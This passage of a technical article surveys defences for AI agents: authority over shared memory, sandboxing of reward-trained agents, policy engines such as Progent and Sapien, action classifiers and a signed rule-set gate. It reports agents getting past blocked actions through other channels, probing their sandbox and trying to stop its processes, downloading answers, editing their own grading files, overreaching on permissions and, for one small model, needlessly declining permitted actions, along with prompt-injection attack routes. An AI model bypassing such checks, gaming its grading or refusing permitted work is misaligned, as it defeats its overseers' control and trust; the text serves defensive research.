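If a junior engineer is not allowed to restart the payment service, the agent is not allowed to restart it for them, even if it could for an administrator.

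Shared memory is a hard case for this rule. Suppose the junior engineer tells the agent that the payment service is always safe to restart, and the agent saves this as a note. A week later, an administrator asks the agent to fix a fault in that service. The agent retrieves the note and restarts the service without checking for payments in progress. The engineer has influenced an action they could not have requested, even though neither session exceeded its caller's authority. The engineer only added a note, and the administrator was entitled to restart the service.

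The formula therefore needs a further condition on who can influence a session. Microsoft assigns four roles:

- Readers can observe the agent but not direct it.
- Users can chat with it but not change its shared behaviour.
- Operators can manage shared settings but not approve high-privilege actions.
- Administrators can approve those actions or delegate the authority to do so.

The role determines a session's tools and credentials, and which memory it can read or write. If the junior engineer is a user, the agent can't save their claim to shared memory. An operator might be able to add it, if shared memory is one of the settings operators manage.

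A stricter rule would load only notes from people with at least as much authority as the caller. But privacy requires roughly the opposite, because a junior engineer shouldn't see what the agent learned in an administrator's session. With both restrictions, each level of authority could use only its own notes. A practical compromise is to have an administrator review each note before it can influence privileged sessions, though this brings back some of the manual work the agent was meant to save.

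The notes an agent writes also need an owner. The agent that deallocated the virtual machine relied on a memory of its earlier work. If a memory draws on messages from several people, the cautious choice is to give it only the authority of the least privileged person.

### Gaps found after the redesign

Microsoft has since found and closed further gaps. One let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different execution channel that bypassed the hooks meant to intercept it. Gemini CLI completed a blocked write in much the same way in tests by Li and colleagues. Moving a check out of the agent's reach protects the check from tampering but doesn't guarantee that every action goes through it. Anderson's definition of a reference monitor includes protection from tampering and coverage of every action as separate requirements.

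The other gap was that an MCP server could add tools without notice after an operator had approved it based on the tools it offered, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. An operator could record a digest of the approved tool descriptions and check the current descriptions against it at each connection. This would reveal new or altered descriptions, but not a change in the server's behavior if its descriptions stayed the same.

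### Trusting nothing inside the sandbox

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini by rewarding agents for high scores, so agents could gain reward by exploiting any weakness in the scoring. They assumed that the model would use every capability a training environment exposed. The agents had administrator rights in their gVisor sandbox and could rewrite almost any file there, including the compilers, the inputs for grading and the program that ran their commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trusted only gVisor's kernel, the server that sets and grades tasks, and services outside the sandbox such as the network proxy.

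Reference answers stay on the grading server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when the server grades a submission. To detect tampering, the server compares the compilers and grading inputs with a baseline from the start of the task. On Linux, an agent can reset a file's modification time, but it could fake the change time only by setting the system clock, which the sandbox prevents. The server repeats the comparison after grading and before awarding credit.

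The network needed separate attention because agents often turned to another route to the answer when one was closed. Some coding tasks came with a repository whose history included the official fix. With that history removed, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Agents chose whether to download, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that much of the downloaders' score came from the download.

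Zarov and colleagues turned off network access where they could, but some tasks needed to download packages. For those, the proxy checks each request against an ordered list of rules on hosts, paths and request types, and denies anything the list doesn't permit. A task can begin with broad access for setup and switch to tighter rules before the agent's first command. The proxy completes the switch only after closing every connection opened under the old rules, because the agent could otherwise keep using one.

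An agent can find the answer even in a package registry. The public registry for the Go programming language will serve any later version of a project, including one with the fix, and may also have copies of the project under other names that contain it. The researchers therefore placed rules that block the project and its copies ahead of the rule that allows the registry. An operator would have to know the task to write these rules, since the registry is legitimate and most of its contents are harmless.

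Zarov and colleagues also had to decide what should happen when a confinement measure fails. In one group of tasks, agents had to write a program from scratch in a given language, and the grader was supposed to run it inside an inner sandbox. That sandbox had never started, and the grader had silently run submissions with full administrator rights. GitLab handled a similar problem by stopping the job. Zarov and colleagues rejected this because the agent controlled the machine and could deliberately disable the inner sandbox, so that every bad grade became an error that aborted the session before it was graded. Instead, they recorded the failure alongside the grade and relied on checks of the source code and the build.

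The designers considered building and grading submissions on the trusted server, which would have made tampering inside the sandbox irrelevant. But this would also have run the agents' untrusted code next to the reference answers, on a machine that had network access and that every session shared. Running that code there could have made the server itself untrustworthy.

The researchers also saw agents probe the platform itself in 25 environments, including by trying to stop the program that carried out their commands. In one of these environments, a security exercise, 23 of 146 sessions included probing. Agents that tried to stop or trace platform processes or move system libraries ended their own sessions, and the researchers found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. The researchers had to relax some of their checks that blocked honest work.

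### NemoClaw's writable configuration

Pirch and colleagues tried to change NemoClaw's agent configuration in an attack, but the attempt failed. NVIDIA's promotional page *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) similarly describes the configuration folder as immutable and verified by a hash. NVIDIA's technical documentation doesn't support that description for the default settings.

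In version 0.0.34, according to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, the folder starts out writable so that the agent can manage its settings and install skills. An operator can lock it with the "shields up" command. The software includes a digest of the main settings file, but until someone locks the folder, the agent's user account owns both, so an agent that changes the file can update the digest to match. Once the folder is locked, the administrator account owns the digest, and the software won't start if the settings file no longer matches it.

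A more recent page, NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening*, still describes the agent's configuration as writable by default and says this is intentional, while system programs and libraries remain read-only. NVIDIA lists treating the configuration as an isolation boundary as a common mistake. For isolation, it relies on OpenShell's policy and credential placeholders, which the agent can't change by editing its own files.

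The safety of a writable configuration therefore depends on the network rules. NVIDIA warned in the documentation for version 0.0.34 that an agent could edit its settings to send its model requests to an attacker's server. A strict allowlist would block those requests because the server isn't on it. NemoClaw's Personal tier allows connections to almost any address on the two standard web ports, so the same edit could succeed there. NVIDIA recommends that tier only for trusted personal work.

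NVIDIA has also moved OpenShell's enforcement further from the agent. In an earlier design, a supervisor ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process. In the newer design, the part of the sandbox that runs the agent has no direct network access and must request each connection from the supervisor over a private channel. With Docker, a common container system, OpenShell turns off the container's networking, so a program can't reach the network by ignoring its proxy settings.

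Some of NemoClaw's components still run under the same user account as the agent. In version 0.0.34, the gateway that handles the agent's connections normally ran under a separate account. Without that separation, the agent could stop the gateway and restart it with altered settings. When OpenShell prevents processes from gaining privileges, the gateway can't switch to its own account, so the separation fails. NVIDIA's newer documentation lists the shared account as a known limitation. The agent can stop or imitate the gateway, and a health check confirms only that some process is responding.

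OpenShell still contains all of these processes, so an agent that takes over the gateway remains subject to the outer network and file rules. Operators who need separate accounts can run NemoClaw outside OpenShell, but they lose that containment. Otherwise, NVIDIA advises them to keep OpenShell and recreate the sandbox if they suspect the agent has interfered with the gateway.

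## Checking each action against a policy

An agent can stay inside its sandbox and obey the network rules but still misuse what it can reach, for example by using a payment service to pay the wrong person. A policy engine addresses this by checking each action the model requests against written rules before the harness carries it out.

### What the engine receives and returns

The engine checks only the name of the tool and the arguments the model has supplied, such as a file path or a recipient, and ignores the model's reasoning. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The engine collects the rules for that tool and tests the arguments against their conditions. It tries the rules that forbid a call first, then the rules that allow one. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

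Suppose the coding agent's operator has written two rules. The agent may write to any file in the workspace, and it may not write to the permissions file.

| Requested action | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the faulty source code | The rule allowing writes in the workspace | Goes ahead |
| Add a line to the permissions file | Both rules, but the engine tries the prohibition first | Blocked |
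| Upload the test log to a file-sharing site | None | Blocked by default |

Default denial blocks the upload even if the operator didn't foresee it. But it doesn't narrow a permission that is too broad, and these rules still let the agent weaken the failing test.

When Progent blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user, or return an error to the agent. By default it returns a message with the reason and a request to continue with other tools or arguments. Rex, an AWS program that checks every file and network operation in an agent's script, also returns an error the agent can reason about, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026). Such messages help an uncompromised agent work around an overly strict rule, but they also reveal what the rule checks to a hijacked one, so the rules have to work even against an attacker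 who has read them.

The action carried out must also be the one the engine approved. Between the check and the operation, another program could replace an approved file with a link to a different one. Rex reduces this risk by using a file it has already opened, where possible, instead of looking up the name again.

### Two safe actions that are unsafe together

Suppose the fault appears only with one customer's file, so the agent has to read that file, and the repair also needs a library from the web. Both actions are reasonable, but a web request made after the agent reads the file could leak its contents. A stateless rule depends only on the current action, so it must either block one of the two actions or allow that risk. A stateful rule can also depend on earlier actions.

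This one needs two states. In q₀ the agent has not read a customer file, and in q₁ it has. The run starts in q₀, and the function δ gives the next state:

δ(q₀, read) = q₁
δ(q₀, send) = q₀
δ(q₁, read) = q₁
δ(q₁, send) is undefined

Here "read" means reading a customer file and "send" means making a web request. Any other permitted action leaves the state unchanged. The engine refuses an action if δ is undefined for it.

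An agent that downloads the library and then reads the file follows the rule. If it reads the file first, the engine blocks the download, even though the download contains no customer data. No action leads back to q₀, so the agent can't finish the repair without help.

The state also has to persist between sessions. Otherwise, the agent can copy the customer's data into a scratch file and send the copy in a new session, which starts in q₀. InfoQ (2026) warns that rules over sequences of calls are meaningless without a trustworthy log of events. The log contains sensitive data, so the operator must decide how long to keep it.

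### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) used almost the same machine, with the rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. He proved that a monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

The proof relies on such a monitor observing only one run, and only up to the present step. It must therefore check that run without comparing it with other runs the program might have produced. Any violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. If the run so far breaks the rule, no later step may make it acceptable, because the program might stop before taking that step. Rules about an agent's past actions can meet these conditions, and Basin et al. (2012) give history-based access control as an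 example of the class.

A rule that the agent must eventually report a fault fails the second condition, because an agent that has not reported yet might still do so. In the whistleblowing scenario that Zarov and colleagues ran, a monitor could have stopped engineers from signing the doctored report, but it could not have made them tell the regulator. An operator could forbid all other work until the agent reports, but the agent could still choose to do nothing. A monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class, for example by filing the report itself.

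A monitor can enforce a deadline only if it controls what the deadline counts. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a limit on execution steps, because it can halt the program before the next step, but not a limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

A rule that web requests must reveal nothing about the customer's file fails the first condition. A request reveals something if the agent would have sent a different one had the file been different, and a single run can't show whether it would have. The two-state machine enforces a stricter rule instead, so it also blocks harmless downloads. Even this rule prevents leaks only if the engine recognises every way of sending data. Schneider warned that some ways may lie deep inside the system. Publishing source code is one such way for the coding agent.

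### Strands Box

In October 2026 AWS released a preview of Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for Macs that enforces stateful rules. As Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes it, the operating system confines the agent, whose actions pass through four checkpoints:

- a shell interpreter, for commands
- a Python interpreter, for scripts
- a broker, for MCP tool servers
- a gateway, for network traffic

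All checkpoints use the same engine to decide whether to allow an action, and they record events in one shared history. The rules are written in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS also released in 2026, and the engine denies any action they don't permit. The shared history lets a rule block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. If each checkpoint kept its own history, the network gateway would stay in state q₀ after a read recorded at another checkpoint.

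AWS gives other examples, such as a $100 daily limit on payments. In one demonstration, the agent may post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error naming the rule, so the agent can tell that it should wait.

Another example is a policy that allows an agent to publish code only after the tests pass. The agent could satisfy this rule by weakening the tests, since the history would then record a pass. A better rule would also require that the tests have not changed since the operator approved them.

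An operator can grant the agent direct access to some files for convenience. The operating system enforces those grants, but the engine doesn't check reads and writes to the files or record them in its history. If the grants include the customer's folder, the agent can read it without triggering the rule against later web requests. AWS advises against granting direct access to such files, so that the agent has to reach them through the interpreters.

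Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, acknowledges that the design has a larger trusted computing base than simpler sandboxes. That base includes interpreters and programs that intercept network protocols, and he writes that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". AWS wrote this code in Rust and tested it extensively, but a stateful engine has to interpret the agent's actions, which takes more code than blocking a folder.

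### Rules for one task

A fixed rule set is hard to write for a general assistant because whether an action is right depends on what the user asked for. An assistant with authority to send money acts correctly if it does so when the user asks it to refund a friend, but the same action is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox.

The term "confused deputy problem" comes from a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler let users name a file for its debugging output, and it had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. One user named the billing file in that folder as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write to that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permission. One remedy is to make users pass a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the right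 to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file then can't direct the compiler to it.

An agent reading a hostile email is in a similar position, except that the attacker's request arrives as text mixed with legitimate material. Progent limits the damage by giving the agent only the permissions its current task needs. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes, and a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

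A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, and one of them is to send a summary on Slack. Adding the Slack tool needs approval, but restricting it to one recipient does not. If a later email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model may propose adding the email tool, but the solver will flag the change.

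On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. For this test, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every expansion, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies under these attacks. The first policy, without updates, reduced the share to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the guarantees depend on correct policies and that hostile tool results could lead an update to loosen a policy. The solver's check can prevent such loosening only if the approver sometimes refuses.

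### How Sapien tracks a task

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write a stateful policy at the start, so the rules don't have to be rewritten after each step. The model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so nothing the agent reads later can influence the policy. The policy is a pattern of permitted calls, with conditions that refer to results the agent doesn't have yet.

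For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to list the invoices first. The agent may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in the list. A hostile document can't change the payee, because the policy fixes it.

Sapien turns the pattern into a state machine like the one above, but each state also stores the results of earlier calls. Sometimes a call fits several places in the pattern. For example, if the task is to forward an invoice and answer a question from Bob, an inbox search could belong to either part. Sapien keeps both interpretations and drops one when a later call rules it out. It refuses a call only if no remaining interpretation allows it. When it does, it reports to the agent which argument failed which condition.

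Some conditions depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, the policy can use a language model to answer a yes-or-no question. A hostile document might deceive that model, but the fixed conditions on the tool and the recipient would still apply.

### What Sapien blocks and what it costs

Tiffany and colleagues tested whether a policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches an attacker's goal. They assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely, and that every model consulted on untrusted text gives the answer the attacker wants. Most benchmarks instead plant an injection and count how often the agent obeys it, which mixes the strength of the policy with the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it needed a tool that the policy forbids, and as successful if the policy permitted a known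 way to carry it out or one that an adversarial model found. They judged the remaining cases by hand.

The tests compared Sapien with a simple list of the tools each task may use, and with no policy. They used the benchmarks AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools.

| Test | Attacks blocked by the tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien | Tasks completed with Sapien |
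|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% | 1–5 fewer of 97 than with no policy |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32% | 65% | Success rate within 4% of that with no policy |
| 20 Toolathlon tasks, 40 attacks per model, four models | 23–35% | 63–85% | 43 of 80, against 45 with no policy |

The tool list does badly on Toolathlon because Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that use the task's own tools. One attack changes a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation in a file the agent has to write anyway. Sapien has trouble with these too. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that succeeded against it depended on the meaning of text, which can't be checked with a fixed condition.

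The loss of two tasks in 80 is small enough to be chance, but the slowdown is clearer. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On the short AgentDojo tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time. When Sapien blocked legitimate work, the cause was often a wrong guess about the data, such as expecting "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

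These results are weaker evidence for coding agents. The researchers removed Toolathlon's tool for running arbitrary Python from every agent and required Sapien to specify which terminal commands it would permit. A condition can easily check a payment's recipient, but checking what a program will do requires analysing the program, and coding agents mostly run programs.

### Whether a new policy for each task is invariant

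Sapien normally keeps the governing rules fixed (Rₜ = R₀) throughout a task. The agent's observations affect which calls match the rules, but not the rules themselves. A stronger requirement is that the policy reflects what the user intended. Tiffany and colleagues call this a "policy integrity invariant" and admit that it is informal.

The model's policy may be wrong. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" will produce a broad policy that could permit almost anything. The model also relies on the tools' documentation, which Sapien assumes is accurate, so a hostile tool server could influence the rules through its descriptions. A digest taken after the model has written the policy would reveal later tampering but not a mistake in the original.

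Sapien also allows one exception. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the model fills in part of the policy after the agent fetches the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the rules. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user delegated this power, and that the only alternative is to permit every tool after the fetch. Both points are reasonable, but the policy still changes during the task, so Rₜ no longer equals R₀.

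Progent instead lets its rules change during a task but guarantees that they cannot be loosened without approval. Other researchers have built similar gates with proved bounds for learning agents. Progent also lets the operator write a fixed policy that overrides the one for the task. If the fixed policy put the permissions file off limits, no policy the model writes for a task could grant access to it.

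A person can also check model-written rules before they take effect. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes Greenlight, an AWS service in preview, which has a model draft rules from a company's procedures and past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts and for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a proposed change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Human review suits rules that last for months better than rules for a single request, because reviewing a policy for each request would take up much of the time the agent saves.

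### Classifiers and human approval

Some harnesses use a model to judge each action directly. Since August 2026, Claude Code has done this by default for most individual and team customers, in what Anthropic calls auto mode. A classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

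A classifier can evaluate actions that an operator did not anticipate when writing rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude responded to a request for read-only access to billing by choosing a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch. An operator could write a rule against that role, but would first have to foresee the problem.

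Classifiers also make mistakes that vary from case to case. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If its errors were independent, a hijacked agent making three attempts would get at least one past it about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). A written rule produces the same result every time, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a blocked action.

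The testers did much worse, catching only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic makes the product and so has an interest in the result. Real developers may also be more careful than the testers, who were not protecting their own work. The study does not report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Even so, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

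An independent test of prompt injection is less informative about the classifier because most of the protection came from the models. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without permission checks.

People who tire of permission prompts often turn them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two common ways to avoid them: a sandbox, which needs new configuration for each new capability, and a setting that skips every check. Others write rules that are far too broad, and many Claude Code users have allowed every command that starts Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such rules and applies narrower ones before the classifier runs, so a written prohibition applies even when the classifier would have missed the danger.

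Habituation also weakens designs that leave the final decision to a person, including Progent's approvals and Microsoft's requirement that someone approve every change its Azure agent makes. Prompting people less often may help, and only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Sapien doesn't prompt anyone and returns each refusal to the agent.

What people review may also matter. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the high rejection rate shows that many of them read the plans.

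## Rule sets that a learning agent cannot widen

A policy for a single task may last only minutes, but an agent that works for months collects memories and skills and may get new weights. Its operator may welcome all of these changes as long as the agent's permissions stay the same. *Governed Individuation* (July 2026) describes an architecture that keeps the governing rules constant while letting the decision policy change freely, and proves bounds on how often the architecture can fail.

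### The frozen rule set and its digest

The operator writes a rule set, S, before the agent starts. S contains the agent's mandate, a list of prohibitions, and a ceiling, which is the set of effects the operator permits. The system computes a digest of S, called H, and recomputes it every time the agent starts. Weights, memory, skills and tool versions are not part of S, so they can change without changing H.

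Other schemes identify an agent by a digest of its weights or code. That works badly for an agent that learns, because the first update changes the digest even if the permissions stay the same. A digest of the rules has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't change if a supplier replaces the model.

The researchers tested whether behaviour would reveal such a swap by putting 24 multiple-choice questions about safe conduct to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, three times each. Both models chose the approved answer every time, so a monitor that compared only these answers would not detect one model replacing the other. An operator who needs to know which model is running therefore needs separate evidence, such as hardware attestation.

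H is also evidence of S only at the moment the system computes it. If something changes S while the agent is running and restores it before the next start, the digests will still match. Between starts, the rules stay fixed only if the agent cannot write to them.

### Judging an action by its effect

A gate checks every action before it runs. An agent can describe an edit as "update value" whether it changes the source code or the test, so the gate ignores the description and works out what the action would do. In the software experiments, it classified each action by the file it touched. For the coding agent that has to repair a failing test, such a gate would work like this:

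| Agent's description | What the action touches | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix rounding error" | The source code | Code repair | Allowed |
| "Update value" | The failing test | Change to the evaluator | Refused |
| "Update value" | The permissions file | Change to the rules | Refused |
| "Check configuration" | The access token | Access to a secret | Refused |

Let eff(a) be the set of effects that action a actually has, and let L be the ceiling. The action is permitted if eff(a) ⊆ L. The gate must allow or block the action before eff(a) is known, so it computes an estimate, A(a), of everything the action might do, and allows the action only if A(a) ⊆ L.

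The estimate is sound if it includes every effect the action could have. A gate with sound estimates never allows a forbidden effect, but it may block harmless actions, such as running a program that would write to the tests only under a condition that never arises.

### A bound that does not depend on learning

The main theorem rests on what *Governed Individuation* calls the write-set discipline. No learned part of the agent may write to S, the ceiling, the store of operator signatures or the gate's code. What the agent learns can influence which actions it proposes, but every action still has to pass the gate. Under this assumption, Theorem 1 states that over a run with n checks,

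P(at least one executed action has a forbidden effect) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

Here δ_A(n) is the probability that the gate's estimate misses an effect in at least one of the n checks. The term δ_impl covers implementation failures, such as an action that bypasses the gate, and δ_hash covers replacing the rule set with a different one that has the same digest.

If an action a ran after passing through the gate, then A(a) ⊆ L. If the estimate also included all the action's effects, then eff(a) ⊆ A(a) ⊆ L, so the action was permitted. A forbidden effect can therefore occur only if the estimate missed an effect, the action bypassed the gate, or the ceiling was not the one the operator approved. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Learning doesn't add another way for a forbidden effect to occur, because the learned parts cannot change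 the ceiling or the gate.

The bound does not depend on the quality of what the agent has learned. If the coding agent wrongly concludes that weakening tests is good practice, it will propose this more often and the gate will refuse more often. This will waste the agent's time but will not change its authority.

Even a very accurate gate can fail over a long run. Suppose it wrongly allows a forbidden effect in one check out of 100,000, and that its errors are independent. Over 10,000 checks, the probability of at least one error is

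1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Over 100,000 checks, the risk of at least one error is 63%. To keep that risk below 1% over 10,000 checks, the error rate would have to be about one in a million, and establishing such a low rate takes millions of error-free trials.

Assuming that the gate's errors are independent is also generous, because a gate that runs fixed code makes the same mistake whenever an agent proposes the same action in the same circumstances. An agent rewarded for an action that the gate wrongly allowed may learn to repeat it, as the agents in Avalon-M1 learned to look for other routes to the answer. The gate's error rate could then be close to 1 on this agent's proposals even if it were tiny on ordinary ones.

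The theorem is therefore independent of learning only if δ_A(n) covers the worst proposals any agent might make. For a gate with fixed code, this nearly requires that the gate have no blind spot an agent could find.

### New skills and combined effects

Theorem 2 extends the result to agents that write their own skills and combine them without limit. It assumes that the gate's estimates are sound for the basic operations, and that its estimate for a combination includes the effects of each part and anything the parts do together. It follows by induction, from basic operations to larger programs, that the estimates are sound for every combination, so a skill that passes the gate cannot exceed the ceiling, however large the collection of skills grows.

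The ceiling may allow a program to read a customer's file and also allow it to send data to a website, so the condition about what the parts do together is needed to catch a program that sends the file to the website. The researchers define the flow of protected data to the network as a separate effect, which neither step has alone. The gate rejects the program if the ceiling doesn't include that effect.

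Theorem 1 applies to the effects of each action separately. If the agent reads the file in one action and sends it in the next, the gate would need a record of earlier actions, like the shared history in Strands Box, to catch the leak.

### What the operator signs

If the agent needs more authority, the operator signs an update that replaces S with a new rule set, S′. The signature covers H, both rule sets, a reason, the time and a nonce (a number used only once). An update that only tightens the rules needs no signature, but an update that swaps one permission for another does, because the new ceiling is not a subset of the old one.

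According to Theorem 3, the probability that the agent widens its own ceiling is at most the probability that it forges a signature, plus the probability that it finds another rule set with the same digest, plus δ_impl. Standard cryptography makes forgeries and matching digests extremely unlikely, so δ_impl is the term that matters in practice.

The signature protects the ceiling only if the signing key stays secret. The write-set discipline restricts only where the agent can write, so the operator also has to keep the key somewhere the agent can't read. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that persuades the operator to sign.

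Including H in the signature prevents anyone from applying an update to a different rule set. The nonce is needed because an old update can become applicable again. If the operator widens the rules from S to S′ and later returns to S, the digest is H again, so the old update matches the current rules and its signature is still valid. The runtime will reject it only if it keeps a record of the nonces it has already accepted.

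An update that only tightens the rules cannot give the agent more authority, even if the operator has not signed it. But if the agent can request such updates, a hijacked agent might remove permissions it needs for its work. The operator would then have to sign an update to restore them.

### Models that edited their own grading files

The researchers tested the gate on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each task gave the model a faulty source file and a failing check in a sandboxed repository. The model could write any content to any file and describe its action in any way. If the check still failed, the model received repeated messages reporting the failure.

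In 27% of runs, Mistral proposed editing the file that graded its work, and Qwen did so in 31%. The models rarely or never did this on tasks they could solve honestly. However, on its hardest task (even Fibonacci numbers for Mistral, checking for balance for Qwen), each model proposed such an edit in all 12 runs, which used different random seeds. Without the gate, the system carried out these edits, though none produced a passing result. With the gate, the models made the same proposals but the system executed none of them.

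The gate did not block real repairs that a model could make. Qwen repaired the Fibonacci program in 12 of 12 runs with the gate and 9 of 12 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On each model's hardest task, no run produced a real repair with or without the gate.

The rates of attempted tampering are more informative than the zero rate of successful tampering. They show that a model can attempt it every time on one task and never on another, so a clean record on easy tasks is poor evidence about hard ones. The researchers describe the zero rate as a consequence of the design, not an estimate. The same monitor decides what the gate refuses and what counts as a forbidden edit, so the zero rate is no evidence about effects that the monitor would misclassify.

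These models are also small by current standards, and they were bad at cheating. A more capable model might tamper less often but succeed more often when it did, and there is no way to estimate either rate from this experiment.

### Thirty-two disguised actions

To measure the gate's errors directly, the researchers wrote 32 tests that disguised forbidden actions. The tests covered four effects: changing a grading file, reading a secret, changing the policy and tampering with a log. Every action would have had its forbidden effect if the monitor had let it run.

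| What the monitor examines | Forbidden actions allowed |
|---|---|
| The action's name and stated purpose | 24 of 32 (0.75) |
| Forbidden keywords | 16 of 32 (0.50) |
| The file that the action would reach, worked out beforehand | 8 of 32 (0.25) |
| Also the files that the program opens as it runs | 0 of 32 (0.00) |

The fall from 0.75 to 0.00 supports judging actions by their effects, but it is weaker evidence that the strongest monitor would stop a new attack. The researchers used the same eight disguises for all four effects, and each monitor did equally well on every effect, so the 32 tests amount to little more than eight independent ones. Eight trials without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. That limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of what an attacker might try, and the researchers wrote the tests themselves.

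The researchers also knew before they built the strongest monitor that one kind of disguise in the suite had defeated the weaker ones, according to *Governable Individuals*, a companion article by the same team. The strongest monitor's success against that disguise shows that they fixed a known weakness.

The strongest monitor detects only the files that a program opens within its own process. It doesn't cover programs that the first one starts, or native code, which runs directly on the processor. The researchers suggest that tracing system calls could extend it to both. This gap matters for the coding agent because its test command starts other programs. A Landlock rule against writing to the permissions file would cover those programs too, so an ordinary sandbox is a stronger gate than this monitor for some effects on files.

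In all these tests, the forbidden effects involved identifiable files. The researchers did not build a sound checker for open-ended actions, such as arbitrary shell commands or generated scripts. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will have a given effect. A checker that refuses every program it can't analyse can still be sound, but it would refuse much of a coding agent's ordinary work. The researchers recommend limiting the agent to a narrower set of structured actions whose effects a monitor can follow, which makes the agent less flexible.

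### Whether the agent can learn the rules

An agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions gets little done, even if the gate stops every one. By Theorem 4, the expected rate at which the gate refuses the agent's actions in new situations is at most the sum of the probabilities that the agent's learned principle does not cover the forbidden action, that the model does not follow the principle, and that no permitted alternative exists.

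*Governed Individuation* also reports tests of whether agents can learn such a principle from past refusals. A model summarised its refusals in one sentence and used that sentence to choose actions in new scenarios with different forbidden options. In most scenarios, a robot chose between physical actions. In one comparison, the researchers shuffled the refusal records so the reasons no longer matched the actions. In another, the principle came from an unrelated kind of prohibition.

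| Model | Forbidden proposals without memory | With the learned principle | With shuffled refusals | With an unrelated principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 43% | 28% | 43% |

The researchers preregistered a prediction that the learned principle would beat both alternatives, but shuffled refusals worked equally well for Mistral and better for the other two models. Even the improvement over having no memory was not statistically significant, since each model faced only seven new tasks.

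The researchers also predicted that a learned principle would be more precise than a general reminder to be careful. To test this, they added permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones, such as reading a public settings file instead of a secret. Mistral's principle reduced its forbidden choices from 86% to 11%, but the model also needlessly declined 26% of the permitted actions, compared with none under the general reminder. For the other two models, the principle and the reminder gave statistically indistinguishable results.

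The small models seem to have learned caution rather than the operator's rule. Qwen's principle was to avoid actions that could cause harm or violate safety protocols without authorisation, which doesn't identify any particular action as forbidden. The one exception was in a version of the first experiment with software decisions, where Mistral's principle reduced forbidden proposals from 14% to zero while shuffled refusals left them at 14%.

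GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no forbidden choices and declined no permitted actions, with or without a principle. The scenarios were too easy to show whether these models could learn a new rule from refusals. Theorem 1 does not depend on these results, because the gate works the same way whatever the agent has learned.

### Robots that keep learning

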